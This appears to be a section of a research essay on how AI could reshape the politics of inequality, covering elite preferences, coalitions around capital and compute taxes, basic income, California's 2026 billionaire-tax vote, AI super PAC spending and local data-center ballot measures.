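Few surveys reach the rich. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 very wealthy people around Chicago. Only 19 percent thought the government should see to it that everyone who wants a job can find one, compared with 68 percent of the general public. That question would matter a great deal if AI replaced many workers, but such a small, local sample may not represent wealthy Americans in general.

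Technology founders hold different political views from other rich people. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a survey of nearly 700 founders and leaders of technology companies, most of them millionaires, and more than 1,100 political donors. The technology entrepreneurs were at least as liberal on redistribution as Democratic donors, but about as conservative on regulation as Republican donors. Good Authority reports that 74 percent of the entrepreneurs wanted labor unions to lose influence, compared with 33 percent of Democratic citizens. A majority agreed with a statement that the government should regulate markets lightly and then redistribute generously.

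Broockman and colleagues think founders hold these views only partly because they have a lot to lose from regulation. They found many of the same views among Stanford computer science majors, who had no companies yet, but not among biology majors. People who already like markets and entrepreneurs seem to choose the industry.

Founders with these views would tend to oppose steering and accept higher taxes, and some heads of AI companies have spoken this way. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the response to AI will "involve taxes on people like me". They also quote OpenAI's call for more revenue from capital, including higher taxes on capital gains at the top. Public statements are easy to make, however, and a company may prefer to discuss a future tax rather than a present rule.

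The survey is also old, dating from February 2017 according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), an account by one of its authors. Since then, many chief executives, investors and founders have moved toward the Republican Party, while many technology workers remain liberal, according to Fortune (2025). Executives' complaints about regulation fit the survey's findings, but their complaints about punitive taxes fit less well. Workers and owners in the same industry may therefore push for different policies, even though many of the workers hold shares.

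### Whose preferences governments follow

Government matters most if it responds more to the rich than to everyone else. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the opinions of Americans at different incomes. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. The average citizen's views made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for those of affluent people and interest groups.

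Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Enns (2015) argued that the middle class therefore usually gets its way even if politicians listen only to the rich. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reexamined the same 1,779 proposals and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of them. The rich won 53 percent of these disputes. So most of the evidence for rule by the rich is a small edge on a small share of the proposals, though those proposals may be important.

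Research since then suggests that the rich in general have a modest advantage. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) finds this by comparing policy and opinion in many European countries. Broockman and colleagues cite a study by Lax, Phillips and Zelizer in which American politicians almost always sided with supporters of their own party, and with the richer ones when rich and poor supporters disagreed. On that evidence, the views of wealthy Democrats or Republicans matter most once their party is in power.

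The "affluent" in Gilens and Page's study are people at about the 90th percentile of income, far below the founders of AI companies. Most of them depend on their salaries, so if government listens to them, it is hearing from people with good reason to fear the automation of professional work. Rockall and colleagues found that most British workers at that level have jobs exposed to AI. But Gilens and Page also found that business groups have influence of their own, and firms that buy AI would want to automate that work.

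The agreement between the rich and the middle class may not last. Both now live mainly on pay, so both usually want growth and jobs. If the top tenth came to live mainly on capital, as in the class dissolution scenario, the two groups would disagree more often, and a 53 percent success rate would apply to many more decisions.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes why workers might lose their influence altogether. He argues that labor became the scarce input because production needed people, and that this raised pay about twentyfold above subsistence. If machines could do any job, output would become Y = A × F(K, L + M), where human labor L and machines M add up. A strike would then remove only what the machines couldn't quickly replace. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this to politics. They argue that governments and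 companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and would have less reason to do so if AI took over these roles. Owners' preferences would dominate at first, but they expect that competition could eventually push owners aside too, as firms and states that let AI make their decisions outpaced those that did not. Critics answer that people could defend their interests with AI systems that reliably obeyed them, and that the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Norway offers some support for the critics, since it is still a democracy even though the state gets much of its income from oil, but it was already a democracy before it found the oil, and its people still work.

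## Political coalitions around AI policy

As long as people can vote, the owners of AI need allies. In the United States, about 170 of every 1,000 households are in the top tenth by labor income, capital income or both, and the other 830 could outvote them on any question. But the 830 want different things from AI policy. They include electricians, pensioners and graduates who can't find a first job, and a small group can win if it finds allies among them.

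### The alliances each scenario predicts

Among 1,000 households, if the overlap rises to 60 percent, as in Milanovic and Gilman's entrenchment scenario, 140 households are in the top tenth by capital or by earnings, and 60 of them are in both. If the overlap falls to 10 percent, 190 households are in at least one top tenth and only 10 are in both. A high overlap therefore makes the elite smaller but more united.

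Under entrenchment, households with both high earnings and large capital holdings want low taxes on capital and rules that protect their professions, and each aim attracts different allies. A retired couple with a large portfolio agrees with them about taxes but pays higher medical bills if licensing keeps doctors scarce. A young surgeon with student debt agrees about licensing but has no portfolio that would benefit from low capital taxes. Most other households pay higher fees and a larger share of taxes. The natural opposition would be lower-paid workers together with professionals who have no portfolio, but these two groups disagree about licensing.

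In both of their scenarios, Milanovic and Gilman expect the elite to lose its claim to have earned its position. Under entrenchment, members may work hard, but outsiders cannot join them. Under dissolution, education no longer leads to high pay, so members have no achievement to point to. Owners could still appeal to other people's interests, for example by reminding pension savers that they own shares too.

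If AI wipes out high salaries, displaced professionals have to choose between siding with lower-paid workers and siding with owners. A tax on capital income would divide them by how much of that income they have. In the hypothetical 1,000 households, after capital income has doubled and top pay has collapsed, 100 households receive $300,000 each from capital. A 20 percent tax raises $6 million, or $6,000 for every household. A former lawyer without a portfolio gains $6,000, while one who receives $300,000 from capital pays $60,000 and gets $6,000 back, a net loss of $54,000. When the government shares the revenue equally, a household gains if its capital income is below the average, whatever it earns from work.

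In American household surveys, capital income averages about $12,000 for a family of four, while the average family in the overlap gets about $82,000. Most displaced professionals from the overlap would therefore lose from the tax, and it would take a larger share of their income than when they had their salaries. In the example, the tax would have cost the lawyer with a portfolio about 7 percent of her income while she still had her salary, before counting the payment she gets back, but it costs her 17 percent once she has lost the salary and her capital income has doubled.

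Most top earners have no large capital income, so most professionals displaced by AI would gain by joining lower-paid workers in support of taxing capital. This majority is larger in Mexico than in the United States, so displacement would create a broader coalition in countries with low overlap. The two groups could still disagree on other policies. For example, a former lawyer may want her old fees back, while an electrician may welcome cheaper legal advice.

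### Who gains from which policy

The table compares the four groups' direct financial interests in six kinds of proposal. A token is the small unit of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use of their models, and compute is the hardware that runs the models.

| Proposal | Rich in both | Capital-rich only | Labor-rich only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital income or wealth, shared equally | Lose | Lose | Gain | Gain |
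| Universal basic capital or public AI fund, built from owners' shares | Lose | Lose | Gain | Gain |
| Universal basic income, paid from a tax on wages | Lose | Gain slightly | Lose | Gain |
| Tax on tokens or compute, shared equally | Lose as owners, may gain as workers | Lose | Gain if AI replaces them, may lose if they rely on it | Gain, less any rise in prices |
| Licensing rules that reserve work for people | Gain if licensed | Lose through higher fees | Gain if licensed | Mostly lose through higher fees |
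| Limits on new data centers | Depends on which shares they own | Depends on which shares they own | Little effect | Gain near a planned site, may lose jobs and tax revenue |

Whether capital owners benefit from a basic income depends on who pays for it. In the original example, average pay is $79,000, so a 10 percent tax on wages gives every household $7,900. A capital-rich household earning $60,000 in wages pays $6,000 and gains $1,900, while a surgeon earning $250,000 pays $25,000 and loses $17,100. Capital owners with modest wages could therefore support a basic income funded by a wage tax, which would leave their portfolios untaxed.

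Limits on data centers can also help the owners of existing ones, who can charge more if towns stop new construction while demand for AI keeps growing. Investors in companies that still have to build would lose.

Licensing also divides the majority. Many electricians and nurses hold licenses, and rules that protect their work raise everyone else's bills. The social workers' association that backed the Illinois ban on AI therapy would not necessarily support similar protection for lawyers.

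### Which policies would last

Growiec and colleagues compare most of these instruments, first with AI that does only some essential tasks and then with transformative AI. They conclude that once AI can do all essential work and nearly all income goes to hardware owners, only policies that spread capital ownership or capital income lastingly reduce inequality.

In that economy, if a tax takes a fraction t of all capital income, the government shares out the revenue equally and no capital belongs to foreigners, their formula becomes

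Var(income) = (1 − t)² × Var(capital income),

where each household's income is divided by the average. A 30 percent tax cuts the variance to 0.7², or 49 percent of what it would have been. A public fund that owned 30 percent of all capital and paid everyone the same dividend would have the same effect.

The tax and the fund differ politically. Under a tax, a few people still own the capital, and they have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. If capital income doubled and the basic income stayed at $6,000, the payment would halve relative to capital income, whereas a fund's dividend would double without a new vote. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their stakes. Otherwise poorer households would sell when they needed money, and ownership would become concentrated again.

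A basic income alone doesn't change the variance in their framework, because it adds the same amount to everyone's income. The variance understates how much the payment helps poor people. If one household has $20,000 and another has $200,000, giving each $10,000 reduces the ratio of their incomes from ten to seven. But the tax that funds the payment largely determines who gains.

In this analysis, a tax on compute has better long-run prospects than a tax on tokens. Compute is hardware, so taxing it reaches the capital that would earn nearly all income. Software is easy to copy, and Growiec and colleagues expect its share of income to shrink toward zero after a temporary rise. A 50 percent token tax would raise 5 percent of national income while AI services earned 10 percent of it, but only 0.5 percent once their share fell to 1 percent. In the short run, a token tax could reduce inequality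 more than a capital tax, because even fewer people own AI software than own capital.

That ranking depends on competition eventually making AI software cheap. Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, worries that a handful of model providers could instead become toll roads for the whole economy. If they kept their pricing power, software would continue to generate income, and a token tax would stay useful for longer. The companies could also shift profits between software and hardware, which would make either tax easier to avoid if it were used alone.

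The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that governments cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build. Taxes on land and energy are also hard to escape, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so even taxing all of that income away would raise little. A consumption tax discourages investment less than a capital tax and could work well during the transition, but it tends to fall more heavily on the poor and would miss resources that AI systems used for anything other than human consumption.

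### Investment, avoidance and capital flight

Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave open how people respond to taxes, and assume households will save enough to keep output growing. This omission is serious because investment matters most when hardware limits production. In Rockall and colleagues' simulation of Britain, for example, a tax on capital shrank output so much that the average worker ended up poorer, though the model may exaggerate the loss.

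A public fund does not avoid this problem. Gardels's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It* describes a plan that came out of a discussion with Silicon Valley leaders. Listed companies above a certain size would give a national fund shares worth 2 percent of their value every year. Every adult who voted in elections would have an account that tracked the stock market, and could withdraw the money after at least 20 years.

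After 20 years of such a levy, the fund would own about a third of each company (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). In a fully automated economy where the levy applied to all capital, that would cut the variance of income by more than half. But an investor expecting a 7 percent annual return would keep only about 4.9 percent, roughly as under a 30 percent tax on the return. The levy would therefore discourage investment even though companies paid no cash.

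The plan covers only listed companies, which gives successful firms another reason to stay private. A 45-year-old who lost her job to AI would have to wait until she was 65 to withdraw any money. Gardels also favors linking accounts to voting, which would give people a stake in the political system as well as in companies but would exclude residents who can't vote.

Companies usually threaten to move abroad in response to such a levy. Gardels thinks American AI companies are unlikely to leave, given the money and political support they receive at home. A proposal that Growiec and colleagues cite would base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so a firm that moved its headquarters abroad but still made 60 percent of its sales in the United States would owe the levy on that 60 percent. Neither idea helps a country such as India, where Leigh warns that cheap AI threatens service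 exports while the owners live elsewhere. Workers there would need their own government to tax foreign companies, or an international agreement.

France's parliament debated a 2 percent tax on fortunes above €100 million, but reduced it to a tax on non-business assets in holding companies. Someone with €500 million would have paid €10 million a year under the original plan, while a founder whose whole fortune is shares in a working company could pay nothing under the reduced version. Exempting business assets protects investment, but it leaves out the assets that would matter most if automation raised profits.

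In an interview with Gilman and Feygin, Milanovic says he thinks tax rates of 45 to 55 percent on richer people are about as high as voters will accept. He would rather spread ownership of assets through tax advantages for small investors, shares for employees, and an inheritance tax that funds grants to all citizens. He found a British Labour Party plan to move up to 10 percent of large companies' shares into employee trusts very similar to his own ideas. But employee ownership protects workers poorly against automation, because a worker replaced by AI may lose her claim to the trust along with her job.

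### California's vote on billionaires

In November 2026, Californians voted 52.8 to 47.2 percent against Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on most of a billionaire's wealth, including stakes in companies. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reports that a health workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed the tax and expected it to raise $100 billion for healthcare and education. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one and spent less than half a cent for each dollar of tax they avoided.

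California voters defeated a one-time tax on billionaires that would have applied to about 200 people, by Gardels' count. It would have passed easily if people voted only according to their own tax bills. The opposition included Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood of California and the California Teachers Association, who argued that a one-time tax wouldn't solve the state's budget problems. Opponents also warned that the rich would leave (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*).

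That warning matters more in California than it would nationally. The top 1 percent of taxpayers provide half of the state's revenue from income and capital gains taxes, which supply two thirds of its general fund, so this group pays for about a third of the fund. If departures cut that revenue by a tenth, the state would lose about 3 percent of the fund every year. Although teachers and health workers may both depend on public money, one of their unions saw the tax as new revenue and the other sided with those who doubted it.

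A one-time tax on existing wealth should not discourage future investment if people believe it will happen only once. SEIU-UHW weakened this argument by promising to try again in 2028 if the legislature did not fund healthcare. Voters also passed Proposition 42, a billionaire-backed measure that creates an obstacle to future wealth taxes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

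The same California voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026), *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*. An income tax applies to a surgeon's salary every year, but it applies to a founder's gains on her shares only when she sells them. If other places voted the same way while AI shifted income from salaries to unsold shares, their taxes would fall mainly on the shrinking kind of income.

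### AI money on both sides of the midterms

Owners of AI companies disagree about regulation. In the 2026 midterm elections they funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

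The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Commercial interest may explain part of this split, since safety rules can burden new companies more than established ones, and an investor in many young companies wants fewer rules. The donors may also sincerely disagree about the dangers. Either way, the dispute is hard to predict from the four groups because the people on both sides are extremely rich in capital.

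AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, with poor results for the industry. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI committees together had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

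These results don't prove that voters were punishing AI money. Committees put the most into close races, and Democrats won control of Congress. Most Republicans that either network supported lost, although the two networks had opposite goals, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. The money may also buy influence after the election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) notes that crypto committees spread small amounts across races their candidates were sure to win, partly to reward loyalty.

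### Data centers, party and place

Opposition to data centers has produced the broadest coalition so far. In November 2026, voters in ten states faced 41 local ballot measures and favored restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of them. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Urbana and Piqua banned them outright. In a poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

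Opponents of data centers have little else in common. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organizers have fought the projects for years over pollution and utility costs. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a Texas organizer says rural counties resented the state for claiming to lack money for schools while giving data centers tax breaks. The cost of one exemption in Texas is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. Republicans have begun to back away from policies they once championed, and New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers in July.

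The burden of a higher electricity bill depends on a household's total income, whether it comes from wages or capital. An extra $300 a year is 0.5 percent of a $60,000 income and less than 0.1 percent of a $400,000 income, so lower-income households have the stronger reason to object. But people who object to a data center only need to live near it. They don't need to agree about taxes, unions or licensing, so their alliance is easy to form but hard to extend to other AI policies.

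Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, collects evidence on whether people's own finances explain their views. Economists at Morgan Stanley found that the top fifth of American earners hold $49.8 trillion in equity and earn $8.3 trillion a year from work. They estimate that a top-earning household's portfolio has to rise by only 4 percent to offset a 1 percent fall in pay. That fits the condition for gaining from automation if shares yield about 4 cents per dollar a year. By the same arithmetic, the bottom 40 percent of earners, who hold $1.7 trillion in equity and earn $1.8 trillion a year, would need a rise of about 26 percent.

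American households' wealth grew by $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and half of that came from stocks. If the top fifth received 87 percent of the stock gains, matching the proportion of stocks they own, those gains would offset a lasting pay cut of about 4 percent. Top earners as a group have so far had good financial reasons to accept AI, though many of them own little.

Polls show that owning stock doesn't make people welcome AI. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area. Since 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022, at least 28 percent must both own stock and oppose a local data center. That is about half of all stockholders. Pew found that 57 percent of Americans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so at least a quarter of stockholders must share that view. Most stockholders own small amounts, and some may expect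 to lose more in pay than they gain from their shares.

Political coalitions around AI may reflect distrust of the technology and local concerns rather than capital income. Six in ten Americans distrust AI to some degree, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs and local control as voters' concerns. The share of Americans who believe that data centers raise electricity bills rose from 43 percent in January 2026 to nearly 60 percent in July, too fast to be explained by changes in people's capital income rank.

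These explanations are hard to separate because people who differ in one way often differ in others. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI were mainly urban and leaned left in 2024, so a difference between parties may partly reflect a difference between jobs. Americans over 55 hold 79 percent of equity, so a difference between age groups may partly reflect what they own. Separating the explanations would require a survey that asks the same people about their pay, shares, party and views on particular AI policies, because national totals don't show how these overlap.

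Job titles also predict AI use less well than economists once assumed. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed surveyed nearly 14,000 workers and found that standard exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. About 17 percent of medical secretaries used AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent, because privacy rules and the serious consequences of errors made them careful. The best predictor of a person's use was earlier experimentation with the tools. These findings concern use, not political opinion, but they give a reason to doubt that everyone in an occupation will respond to AI in the same way.

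### Conflict within the elite

The alliances described so far assume that people with similar incomes act together. Milanovic and Gilman argue that the more dangerous conflict is among the richest people themselves. In their account, the late Roman Republic fell because its leading families could not settle their disputes and each found it useful to mobilize the city's idle population against its rivals, not because the poor rose up. One plutocrat who preferred this tactic to compromise would be enough to destabilize a society with a few enormous fortunes and a large population living on payments from the state.

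Milanovic's second example is the struggle between oligarchs in post-Communist Russia. He thinks serious trouble could begin if the economy no longer needed 15 or 20 percent of the labor force. A basic income would keep these people alive, but it would not give them anything to do. They might also find allies among owners whose capital AI had made worthless, who would have a grievance and some experience of using influence. On this view, rich countries with advanced AI could become less stable than poorer ones, contrary to the usual expectation that development brings a large middle class and political calm.

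The theory of elite overproduction holds that a society becomes unstable when it trains many more people for elite positions than it has positions to offer, because those who miss out have the education and contacts to organize other discontented people. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, for example, all trained in law. If AI eliminated the pay of top earners without investment portfolios, about 9 million American households would lose high salaries. Young graduates may feel the effect sooner, since firms have already cut hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Most of these graduates have neither shares nor a profession to defend, so they have the clearest reason to ally with lower-paid workers.

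Capital owners are also more varied than the focus on technology founders suggests. Jacobin's *American Capitalism Isn't Just Billionaires* (2026) reviews Zidar and Zwick's research on about three million millionaire households that own businesses. Together they hold about $55 trillion, thirteen times the wealth of the 400 richest Americans. Half of those 400 live in four cities, compared with fewer than a quarter of the business owners. An even spread would put almost 7,000 of these households in each congressional district. A car dealer would probably join a technology founder in opposing a wealth tax, but the dealer buys AI rather than selling it, and so would gain if competition or regulation lowered its price.

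The 2026 elections support part of the argument about elites, since rich donors spent tens of millions of dollars fighting each other over AI. But they fought over regulation, mostly through advertising, and neither donor network tried to organize people who had lost work to AI. Rome is also an imperfect guide because its rival leaders commanded armies, while American donors still have to win votes. On data centers, residents acted before politicians did. They blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and by August Democratic candidates in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania were running advertisements against them.
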